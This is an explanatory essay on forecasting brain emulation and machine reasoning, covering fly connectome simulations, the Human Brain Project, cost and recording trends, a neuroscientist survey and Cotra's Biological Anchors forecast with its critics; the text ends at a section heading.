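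A map that includes the nerve cord appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026. It covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fly's central nervous system and took 44 person-years to proofread. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how, two days later, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, used GPT-6 Astra to connect the map to a fly in the video game Minecraft. According to the report, the simulated neurons determined every turn the fly made, but Smith had not yet released the code. Other people soon used simulated fly brains to play Doom, trade cryptocurrency and slice blocks in the rhythm game Beat Saber.

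Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and found that most did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Some projects added a flexible learning program on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's connection strengths by backpropagation. Such a system can learn a game whether or not its wiring comes from a fly, so its success doesn't show that the wiring matters. A shuffling test like Shiu's would help, provided the program is retrained on the shuffled wiring. Mineault writes, "We have not uploaded flies," and regards a full loop through an intact connectome as an unsolved research problem.

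The company's claim of an "emulation" is stronger than its evidence. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, reserve the word for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that gets the behaviour right in any other way a simulation. In feeding and grooming, Shiu's model shares some of the fly's causes, since silencing particular neurons often has the same effect in both. Hardly anyone has checked whether this holds for the rest of the brain. The virtual flies do show how easy it has become to simulate a connectome once someone has mapped it. A student can now do it in days, so running the simulation no longer delays a faithful copy of a fly.

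### The same wiring with different cells

Even a perfect map leaves a mathematical problem, because networks with identical wiring can behave differently if their cells have different properties. Consider a single neuron that excites itself through a connection of strength 0.8. At each step its activity becomes

activity(next) = gain × 0.8 × activity(now),

where the gain is how strongly the cell responds to its input, which the wiring diagram doesn't show. Suppose a brief signal sets the activity to 100:

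| Gain | Activity over the next three steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 80, 64, 51 | The signal fades |
| 1.25 | 100, 100, 100 | The neuron holds the signal in memory |
| 1.50 | 120, 144, 173 | The activity grows out of control |

A person could not tell from the wiring alone whether this circuit loses a signal, holds it or produces something like a seizure. Real networks have many such loops, and each cell has several unknown properties.

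Wiring diagrams of networks without loops are ambiguous too. *Connectomic Constraints on Computation in Feedforward Networks of Spiking Neurons* (2014) proves that, if one assumes only a few basic facts about neurons, any such network, however many layers it has, computes exactly the same thing as some two-layer network. The number of layers in a wiring diagram therefore does not rule out any computation until one knows more about the cells.

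Recording only some of the cells can supply some of the missing information. Suppose the self-exciting neuron sends its output to a second neuron, and an experimenter can record only the second. If the second neuron's activity grows by 20% at each step, the first neuron's must be growing by 20% too, so the hidden gain is 1.50. The experimenter can infer this because the wiring diagram shows where the second neuron's input comes from.

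Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this in artificial networks. They gave a "student" network the same wiring as a "teacher" network that performed a task, but different cell properties, and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's activity. The shared wiring alone was often not enough to make them behave alike. But when the student learned to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons came to match too. Researchers can also use the theory to identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

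This is encouraging for anyone who wants to copy a brain, since recording every neuron in a large one may be impossible. But the student started with the teacher's exact wiring and had to learn only the properties of its cells. A worm model with only synapses would lack some of the routes that signals take, so it might fit the recorded neurons for the wrong reasons and mispredict the rest.

Knowing what a circuit is for can also narrow the choice. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) describes a model of the fly's visual system built from its connectome. With random cell properties, the model correctly predicted whether neurons preferred light or dark, but predicted their preferred direction of motion poorly. Training this model, with its detailed wiring, on a visual task fixed the problem. A model that included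 only how cell types connect to each other predicted the activity poorly even after training.

This may help explain why Shiu's model succeeded with identical cells. It was mostly tested on whether activity in one set of neurons would reach another, which the wiring largely determines in the feeding and grooming circuits. Detecting motion depends on comparing signals that arrive at slightly different times, so the properties of the cells matter more. Reasoning is probably more like detecting motion. To get from "Ann is taller than Bea" to a conclusion about Cat, a brain has to remember one piece of information while it processes another, and the self-exciting neuron shows how much even a simple memory can depend on a property that the map leaves out.

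To test these ideas on a real brain, researchers need the wiring and the activity of the same animal, and such data are extremely rare. One candidate is a young zebrafish whose neurons were recorded for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. The recording covered about 70,000 neurons, probably 70 to 80% of the total. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the fish's connectome in about a year. Modellers could then fit a model's cell properties to the activity of some of the recorded neurons and check whether it predicts the activity of the others.

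## The Human Brain Project and the dates given for copying a brain

The simulated microprocessor could run Donkey Kong even though its map didn't explain how it worked. Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy the physical brain in the same way, without first working out how it reasons. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for this in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three steps: recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its wiring after death, and fitting a computer model to the data.

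If this worked, a forecaster could predict when a brain could be physically copied before anyone discovered how it reasons. The date would depend largely on progress in microscopes, electrodes and computers, which people have measured for decades. But as with the worm, modellers would still have to know how each neuron responds to its input.

### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005. In his TED talk *A brain in a supercomputer*, Markram (2009) said his mission was to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain. Scientific American quotes him as saying that year that "we can do it in 10 years". According to Bernard (2021), in *The Beauty and the Beast*, the European Union then chose the Human Brain Project, also led by Markram, as one of two flagship programmes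 to receive €1 billion over ten years. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* describes many neuroscientists as in an uproar over the idea.

In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, and a network of 18 laboratories left. Scientists protested in an open letter to the European Commission, and in 2015 the project's board replaced the committee. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project had received €607 million by its end in 2023, of which €406 million came from the EU. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review for the Commission, attributes the whole €607 million to the EU.

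The project did not simulate a whole human brain. It produced a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain regions, a detailed map of the hippocampal area CA1 with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, and EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share data and run simulations. Some of its scientists built models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons find where seizures start, and tested them in a trial with 356 people.

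Blue Brain, which the Swiss government funded, ended in 2024. Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* reports that the project employed more than 350 people over its lifetime and modelled 70 million neurons in total, about as many as a mouse has, with 88 billion synapses. But the models are not copies in the sense that matters here, because, according to Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, they capture average information about neurons and their connections and do not reproduce any specific brain.

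### Why the human brain did not arrive

Markram's date may never have been a serious forecast. Frégnac, who took part in the Human Brain Project, writes in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023) that most participants doubted from the start that anyone could simulate a fully digitised human brain in ten years. The final contract also put more emphasis on databases and computing than the winning proposal had. The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary told Scientific American that the project might not have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If the date helped to win the grant, it is poor evidence of what the scientists involved expected.

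The official aim was also broader than the public promise. Pipa and colleagues quote the original grant proposal, which promised to build a shared computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". They judge the project largely by that infrastructure and consider it a success, but accept that scientists still do not fully understand the human brain.

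Frégnac is much more critical. He complains that the project filled 52 well-paid administrative posts at the start and planned to spend €70–80 million on management, as much as the entire budget for theoretical neuroscience. He also thinks the research was too fragmented, telling Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." In his view, simulating a whole brain also proved harder than expected partly because neuroscience lacked the necessary concepts.

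The commentary *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders* objects more specifically that Markram's approach averaged away the differences between neurons, and so failed to confront how a brain's activity depends on such details. The self-exciting neuron from the previous section illustrates the danger. With a gain of 1.00 its signal faded, and with a gain of 1.50 its activity grew out of control. Averaging two such cells gives a model cell with a gain of 1.25, which holds a signal in memory even though neither of the real cells can.

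This objection matters most for forecasts. The project received about 61% of the money it was promised. More money and better managers would surely have helped, but the modellers would still have needed to find out which differences between neurons they could safely ignore.

### A shortage of data

Computers can already run a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China that ran 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). It ran at 1/120 of the brain's speed, so five minutes of simulated activity took about ten hours. The network was not a copy of a human brain, because the researchers guessed at the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

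Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that simulating a brain with the simplest kind of model neuron would take about 20 modern GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. The processors would spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. That is a serious engineering problem, but it doesn't explain why nobody has a good model of a worm, whose neurons would have fitted on a 1980s computer chip. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report, identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier.

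Nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once, which is the threshold Zanichelli and colleagues set for a whole-brain recording. Researchers have reached about 80% in young zebrafish and about half in the worm. In mice, they can film about a million neurons, or just over 1%. In people, they have imaged about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, finely enough to see synapses. That sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them.

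### What a wiring diagram costs

According to the summary, mapping one neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986, when the worm's connectome was published, and is projected to cost about $1 by 2030. The cost would therefore halve about 14 times in 44 years (2^14 = 16,384), or about once every 3.1 years.

The same summary treats $1 billion as the budget for a complete mouse map and $100 billion as the budget for a human one. The affordable cost per neuron is then

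$1 billion / 70 million ≈ $14 for a mouse, and

$100 billion / 86 billion ≈ $1.20 for a human.

The time until the cost reaches one of these targets is

years = halving time × log₂(cost now / target cost).

But 3.1 years is an average of two very different rates. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 a neuron. If we date that figure to 2025, the cost has so far halved only every 5.3 years, and it must now halve every nine months to reach $1 by 2030. If it had halved every 3.1 years since 1986, a map of a mouse brain would have fitted into a billion-dollar budget by about 2018.

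The starting price is uncertain too. A mouse neuron is larger and has more branches than a fly's, and Schons reports that proofreading the software's tracing costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, before any other expense. The year in which a map becomes affordable therefore depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Cost halves every | Mouse, from $100 | Mouse, from $1,000 | Human, from $100 | Human, from $1,000 |
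|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 years (the past rate) | 2040 | 2057 | 2059 | 2077 |
| 3.1 years (the average to 2030) | 2034 | 2044 | 2045 | 2055 |
| 0.75 years (the rate now needed) | 2027 | 2030 | 2030 | 2032 |

The bottom row is harder to dismiss now that proofreading has become much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a program trained on thousands of checked neurons to recognize what a real neuron looks like and reject implausible joins between fragments. According to Schons, it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 leaves roughly $90–260 million, for a total of about $290–560 million, or $4–8 a neuron.

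In theory, then, a map of the mouse brain already fits the billion-dollar budget. Other techniques could lower the cost further. Expansion microscopy uses a swelling gel to enlarge brain tissue up to about twenty times, so ordinary light microscopes can show synapses. The research organisation E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which makes it easier to tell neighbouring neurons apart. Schons thinks these advances could produce a mouse map in about five years for $100 million.

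No one has yet shown that these savings hold for a whole mouse brain. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of one by 2028, which will be a useful test. Until then, a smooth curve is a poor way to predict the cost, because the cost falls abruptly when someone automates the most expensive step. Cutting the budget for a human map from $100 billion to $1 billion would also lower the target to about a cent per neuron, which would take another 21 years to reach at the middle rate.

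### Recording more neurons at once

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording surveyed 56 studies and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once in a living brain had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. Extrapolating this trend, they predicted that recording about 1,000 neurons at once would be possible within 15 years. In *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, Musacchio (2026) finds that this prediction has largely held.

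Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives a doubling time of about 7 years for the last five decades. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) fits only recordings made after 1990 and finds faster growth, with a doubling every 5.2 years for electrodes and every 1.6 years for imaging. It projects that by 2035 electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be commonplace and calcium imaging will reach 10 million. Continuing these lines until they cover every neuron gives very different dates:

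| Method | Doubling time | Neurons in 2035 | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 5.2 years | 10,000 | 2101 | 2155 |
| Calcium imaging | 1.6 years | 10 million | 2040 | 2056 |

A doubling time of 7.4 years moves the electrode date for a mouse from 2101 to about 2130. The imaging dates are earlier partly because neuron counts don't account for the spikes that calcium imaging misses.

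Counting measurements per second allows for this. Filming a million neurons 20 times a second gives 20 million measurements a second. Schons calculates that sampling every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would give 14 billion, 700 times as many. The summary estimates that data acquisition grows about fivefold per decade. At that rate, a 700-fold increase takes about 41 years, so a full mouse recording would be possible around 2066. The same calculation gives about 2110 for a human.

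None of these trends is likely to continue until researchers can record every neuron in a mammal's brain. Electrodes displace tissue, so researchers can't keep adding them until one sits beside every cell, and microscopes cannot resolve individual neurons deep inside a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope that researchers can learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its activity, and then infer the activity of neurons in larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative.

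Even a reliable trend in recording would date the data and not the model. Stevenson and Kording found that some models predicted a neuron's spikes better when they included more of the other recorded neurons, but that accuracy rose only with the logarithm of their number. Suppose that

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₂(*N*),

where *N* is the number of neurons recorded, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each doubling of *N* then adds the same small amount, *b*. Going from 1,000 neurons to 2,000 helps as much as going from a million to two million. Exponential growth in recordings therefore produces only steady improvement in the model, and the improvement should level off once the recordings include most of a neuron's inputs. Models that treat each neuron separately don't improve at all.

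A forecaster would also have to know how accurately a model must copy a brain to reason as that brain does, and nobody has measured that. Small errors may hardly matter, or they may build up as signals pass around loops of neurons. The number of neurons recorded at once doesn't measure progress on this question.

### Asking 312 neuroscientists

Since no trend gives a date for the model, forecasters can ask experts. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They invited people who had published on the physical basis of memory and people listed in the abstracts of a computational and systems neuroscience conference. In the first group, 33 of the 273 people they could reach replied (12.1%), and in the second, 279 of 3,830 did (7.3%).

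A large majority of respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on which neurons connect and how strong their synapses are, rather than on molecular details. The engram experiments partly support and partly complicate this standard account. But respondents did not agree on how much detail someone would have to measure to read a memory from a preserved brain. Most thought that the arrangement of atoms within molecules was too fine to matter and that structures about 500 nanometres across did matter, but there was no clear agreement about the levels in between. More than half thought it would be necessary to measure the types and locations of at least some individual molecules.

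The researchers also asked about a brain preserved perfectly with chemicals and cold. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that it would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median represents neither group well. The median estimate of the chance that a working emulation could in theory be built from such a brain was 40%, assuming only general knowledge of how that species' neurons behave. It rose to 62% if recordings of that individual's brain cells were also available.

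Respondents then gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human emulation are less precise than they look, because respondents had to choose from a list that rose in ten-year steps to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". They could not answer 2105, for example. The ranges show how uncertain a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed with one another.

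The low response rates could have biased the results. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasm for emulation probably didn't affect who started the survey. But about a quarter of those who started did not finish, and people who found the later questions silly may have been more likely to stop. Memory researchers gave a median 30% chance of decoding memories, compared with 50% for the conference group, although the difference was not statistically reliable. Some respondents called their answers "wild speculation" in written comments. The survey is good evidence that neuroscientists are uncertain, but much weaker evidence for the 2125 date.

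### How the required detail changes the date

The disagreement about memory makes the dates more uncertain because finer detail costs more to collect. Imagine four neuroscientists who accept the same trends in technology. The first thinks that a map of synapses is enough, and expects an affordable human map in 2045, as in the middle row of the cost table. The second thinks that a copy also needs many molecular labels, which we assume here make each neuron 100 times as expensive to map. The cost must halve 6.6 more times to offset that increase. If each halving takes 3.1 years, her date is about 21 years later, in the mid-2060s. If each takes 5.3 years, the delay is 35 years.

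The third neuroscientist thinks researchers must also record every spike in the brain before mapping it. The price of the map hardly affects his forecast, because even if the trend in electrode recording continued, electrodes would not reach every human neuron until 2155. The fourth thinks memories depend on something that preservation destroys, so she answers "never". To agree, the four would need experiments that show which details a copy can leave out, rather than better measurements of trends.

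Forecasters also differ about what counts as a human emulation. Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first one, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and the 2030s for a mouse, at about $1 billion. He adds that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not have any particular person's memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation as a copy that behaves indistinguishably from the brain it was based on. This difference in definition may explain some of the gap between the late 2040s and 2125.

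The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also said in May 2026 that a human emulation was probably a few decades away, and that fly and zebrafish emulations could arrive in three to eight years. It was reporting the conclusions of the same team as Schons, which includes one of the institute's scientists, so its statement is not independent support. The estimate for small animals is still useful because researchers can check it soon. A faithful copy of a fly or fish would let them remove one kind of detail at a time and see when the copy stops behaving like the animal, which would narrow the disagreement over detail more than another survey could.

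### If AI does the research

The survey closed in October 2024, so its dates don't reflect advances in AI since then. If AI systems take over much of the research, all the dates could be too late. PATHFINDER supports this argument because it automated the step that accounted for most of Wellcome's estimated cost. AI could also help write better models and choose which experiments to run. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so even a modest number of AI systems capable of doing the research would greatly enlarge the field.

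Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole process to the same degree. Someone still has to raise animals, operate on them, preserve and stain the tissue, and run the microscopes, and many of these steps depend on earlier ones. The effect of AI can be written as

*T* = *P* + *D* / *s*,

where *T* is the total time, *P* is the time for physical work that AI cannot speed up, *D* is the time for everything else, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes the rest. Suppose a programme would otherwise take 40 years and AI makes the rest ten times faster. If only 10 of those years are physical work, the total falls to 13. If 30 of them are, it falls only to 31. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

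Money can shorten some of the physical work. Wellcome's plan for imaging a mouse brain called for 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and 100 microscopes could take the same images in one year. Other work has to happen in order. To test whether a model forms and keeps memories as a real mouse does, researchers must wait for the mouse to learn and remember. The project to record and then map a single young zebrafish began in 2019, took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million, although the fish has only about 100,000 neurons. AI might reduce the number of failed attempts, but it can't make the fish develop faster.

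AI-run research is therefore a good reason to give more weight to dates before 2075 than the survey's respondents did, especially for the map. It does not give a new date, because nobody knows how long it will take to find out which details matter. AI systems that could do most of this research would already match neuroscientists at much of their reasoning, so machines would probably match the brain's performance before anyone had copied a human brain.

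## The Biological Anchors forecast

A physical copy of a human brain is probably decades away. Some people think that no other route to machine reasoning can be dated at all, because nobody can schedule the building of something that nobody understands. Their argument has three premises:

1. A machine that reasons like a person must use the brain's method.
2. Nobody knows the brain's method.
3. Nobody can extrapolate the date of an unknown discovery.

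It would follow that nobody can say when a machine will reason like a person.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, and the experiments on memory, inference and logic support it. The first premise is true by definition if "like a person" means "by the same method", and the conclusion is then hard to reject. If the phrase means "as well as a person", the premise is an empirical claim that may be false. The premise also assumes that people must understand the method before a machine can use it, but brains acquired the method through evolution, without anyone understanding it.

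Most of the objections are to the first premise. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid relying on that premise by forecasting computing power instead of understanding. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputes a common reason for believing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, also expects machines to reason by other means, but he accepts something close to the third premise and doubts that anyone can predict when the invention will come.

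In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky says he wouldn't bet on the view, held by defenders of the first premise, that people reason in ways no AI can match without fundamentally new approaches. He suspects that "true understanding" may just be very good pattern recognition, because people's reasoning often fails in unfamiliar situations. He also complains that the view's defenders have never defined true reasoning well enough to predict what would be difficult for AI systems. And he questions how much the third premise matters, because even if AI needs breakthroughs, a forecast that covers several decades is too early only if researchers fail to make them in that time.

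People also tend to conclude too much from this argument. If nobody can date machine reasoning, it might arrive next year. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from uncertainty that everything will stay normal.

### Computing power in place of understanding

Cotra started from the idea that developers can build a machine that does a task without knowing a method for doing it themselves. They can train a neural network by having it attempt the task a huge number of times and adjusting its connections after each attempt. Training uses computing power in place of understanding, and computing power is expensive but easy to measure. It is counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

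She therefore asked when a developer could first afford enough computing power to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her forecast concerns the model's performance, whatever method it uses.

The approach assumes that a lack of computing power is the main thing holding AI back. One reason to think so, given in the research group Epoch AI's summary of the forecast, is that many of the algorithms behind modern AI had existed for decades and only became competitive when researchers got more computing power. The main gap in the assumption, as Karnofsky notes, is that developers also have to find a way to give the model a huge number of attempts at the right tasks, which could be prohibitively difficult for something like scientific research.

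### How much computing a brain does

In the forecast, the brain serves as proof that some amount of computing is enough for human-level reasoning. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating that amount.

He most trusts estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms well enough to do the same tasks. For example, suppose a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spike a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each spike. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17.

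Other estimates start from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scale up. Carlsmith gives these less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain. A third approach uses physics to find an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, and a brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than that many operations a second.

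Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. The figures also don't estimate the minimum computation needed for a task. In the half minute someone might take to multiply 719 by 41, the brain could perform perhaps 3 × 10^16 operations, while a pocket calculator needs only a handful to get the answer.

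In 2020 a graphics processor that could do about 10^14 FLOP per second cost roughly $10,000, so ten of them already matched Carlsmith's central estimate. But nobody had the software to make them reason like a person. Developers get such software by training it, which takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of a network that used about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image but 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

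### The anchors

Cotra had to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She drew several estimates from the brain, depending on what counts as its training, and called them biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain performs as a person grows up. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP per second the total is about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's median was much higher, about 10^28 FLOP, partly because human-made things tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied that developers had already come very close to training a transformative model.

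The evolution anchor counts the computing in every nervous system among our ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode, a worm like *C. elegans*. With about 10^4 FLOP per second for each worm and about 10^16 seconds of evolution, the total is

10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked this against the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. If living things turned all of it into computation as efficiently as a human body does, the total would be 2 × 10^40 FLOP. They regard that as an upper bound, so Cotra's figure looks at least five times too high.

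The neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They start from a network about ten times the size of a brain, to allow for less efficient design, and multiply three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples.

A second of experience is the time the network takes to process as much as a person takes in during one second, which is three or four words for a language model. Larger networks need more examples. The number of seconds per example, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. The horizon is short for guessing the next word and could be very long for running a research project.

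Her central figure is consistent with 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, examples lasting about nine hours (10^4.5 seconds) and 10^14 examples, which multiply to about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Nobody knew the right horizon, and much depends on whether a network can learn long tasks in short pieces. Karnofsky points out that a model trained only to write a good next sentence could write a whole essay by repeating that step.

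The genome anchor uses the same formula with long examples, but gives the network only as many adjustable numbers as there are bytes in the human genome.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many settings as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
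| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All ancestors since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

### From computing power to a date

When Karnofsky wrote his summary, training a network of that size on very long tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. But Cotra expected the cost to fall, because she assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest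 economy.

One can combine these trends by converting each into orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. A doubling is 0.30 of an order, so the growth in effective computing, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, is

0.30/2.5 + 0.30/2.5 + 0.30/2 ≈ 0.39 orders a year,

or about 2.5-fold. Cotra expected faster growth before 2025, and slower growth once spending and prices reached their limits.

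Combining the anchors and trends gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She released the work as a draft and, in her post *Draft report on AI timelines*, described the particular estimates as "very much in flux".

### How far an error moves the date

The anchors run from 10^28 to 10^41, which looks hopelessly vague for a forecast. But computing grows exponentially, so an error in the requirement moves the date by only

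years = error in orders of magnitude / growth in orders of magnitude per year.

If the required computing is uncertain by four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, the forecast date is uncertain by eight years (4/0.5) when effective computing grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and by four years when it grows by a full order.

Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power, from 10^13 to 10^17, spans four orders of magnitude, and it makes the lifetime anchor uncertain by the same amount. It affects the neural network anchors more, because a larger network also needs more examples. If the number of examples rose in proportion to the network's size, the four orders would become eight, and the forecast would shift by 16 or 8 years. By contrast, Ahuja and Schmidt's correction to the evolution anchor shifts the forecast by about a year and a half at most.

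An error in the growth rate is more serious, because it compounds over the whole period. The largest AI model of 2020, GPT-3, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. With constant growth from there, the median for each anchor would have come within reach in these years:

| Anchor | Half an order a year | One order a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2030 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2038 | 2029 |
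| Genome | 2040 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2043 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2048 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2056 | 2038 |

Doubling the growth rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by more than a decade. Changing the requirement ten-thousandfold shifts the date less than that at either growth rate. At the faster rate, even a developer who had to match all the computing in evolution could do so before 2040. Cotra considered horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. She had spent the least time on algorithmic progress, which is part of the growth rate.

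### Two lessons from flight

Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is mistaken because a brain and an AI system would use resources in very different ways, so the amount one design uses is little guide to what another will need. For example, a brain needs about 20 watts, but engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer long before any computer could reason, so that figure didn't help predict when one would. Someone who bases a forecast on operations per second has to explain why operations are a better guide than watts.

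Yudkowsky also expected new ideas to make the calculation obsolete. An inventor could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900, and he didn't think a steady rate of "algorithmic progress" could represent that kind of change. In *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander paraphrases him as predicting that when human-level AI is only two years away, someone will still be publishing biological estimates that put it 30 years away.

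Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerns assumptions Cotra never made. She claimed only that developers could build AI by brute-force training, not that they would. The title of Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* gives his view of the method's purpose. If brute force would work by a certain year, a cleverer approach can only make the date earlier.

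Treating the forecast as an upper bound is a good answer to the complaint about new ideas, since a better design would bring the date forward. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about resources, because the bound holds only if training on that scale would produce the ability, and the brain is a different system that reached it by a different route. The evolution anchor is the most defensible bound, because evolution did produce human reasoning by trial and error, but it counts only the computing inside the animals and leaves out whatever it would take to simulate their environment.

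Kokotajlo draws a more hopeful conclusion from flight. He argues that the brain's complexity does not show that machine reasoning must be difficult, though people often infer that it does. In his view, evolution tends to produce complicated, mysterious and efficient designs even when a simple and wasteful one would work almost as well. A bird's wing is far more intricate than an aeroplane's, yet engineers solved the remaining problems of flight soon after they had engines powerful enough. If machine reasoning required only a simple network ten times the size of a brain, the brain would look just as complicated as it does.

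The argument is easy to put in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that machine reasoning is hard or easy, and would expect to find a complicated brain with a probability of 99% if it is hard and 95% if it is easy. Having found one, she should put the chance that it is hard at

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%.

The discovery barely changes her mind. Someone who disagrees has to explain why evolution would have made a simpler brain if reasoning were easy to build.

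Kokotajlo's argument removes one reason for thinking the problem is hard, but it doesn't show that the problem is easy. Flight is also an example that favours the argument, since an aeroplane can carry passengers across an ocean but can't land on a twig or feed itself. A crude design with enough power may work if reasoning is more like crossing an ocean, but the comparison is less encouraging if reasoning depends on many abilities that have to work together. Kokotajlo thinks the example gives weak support to the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave only 5%.

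### The review of February 2026

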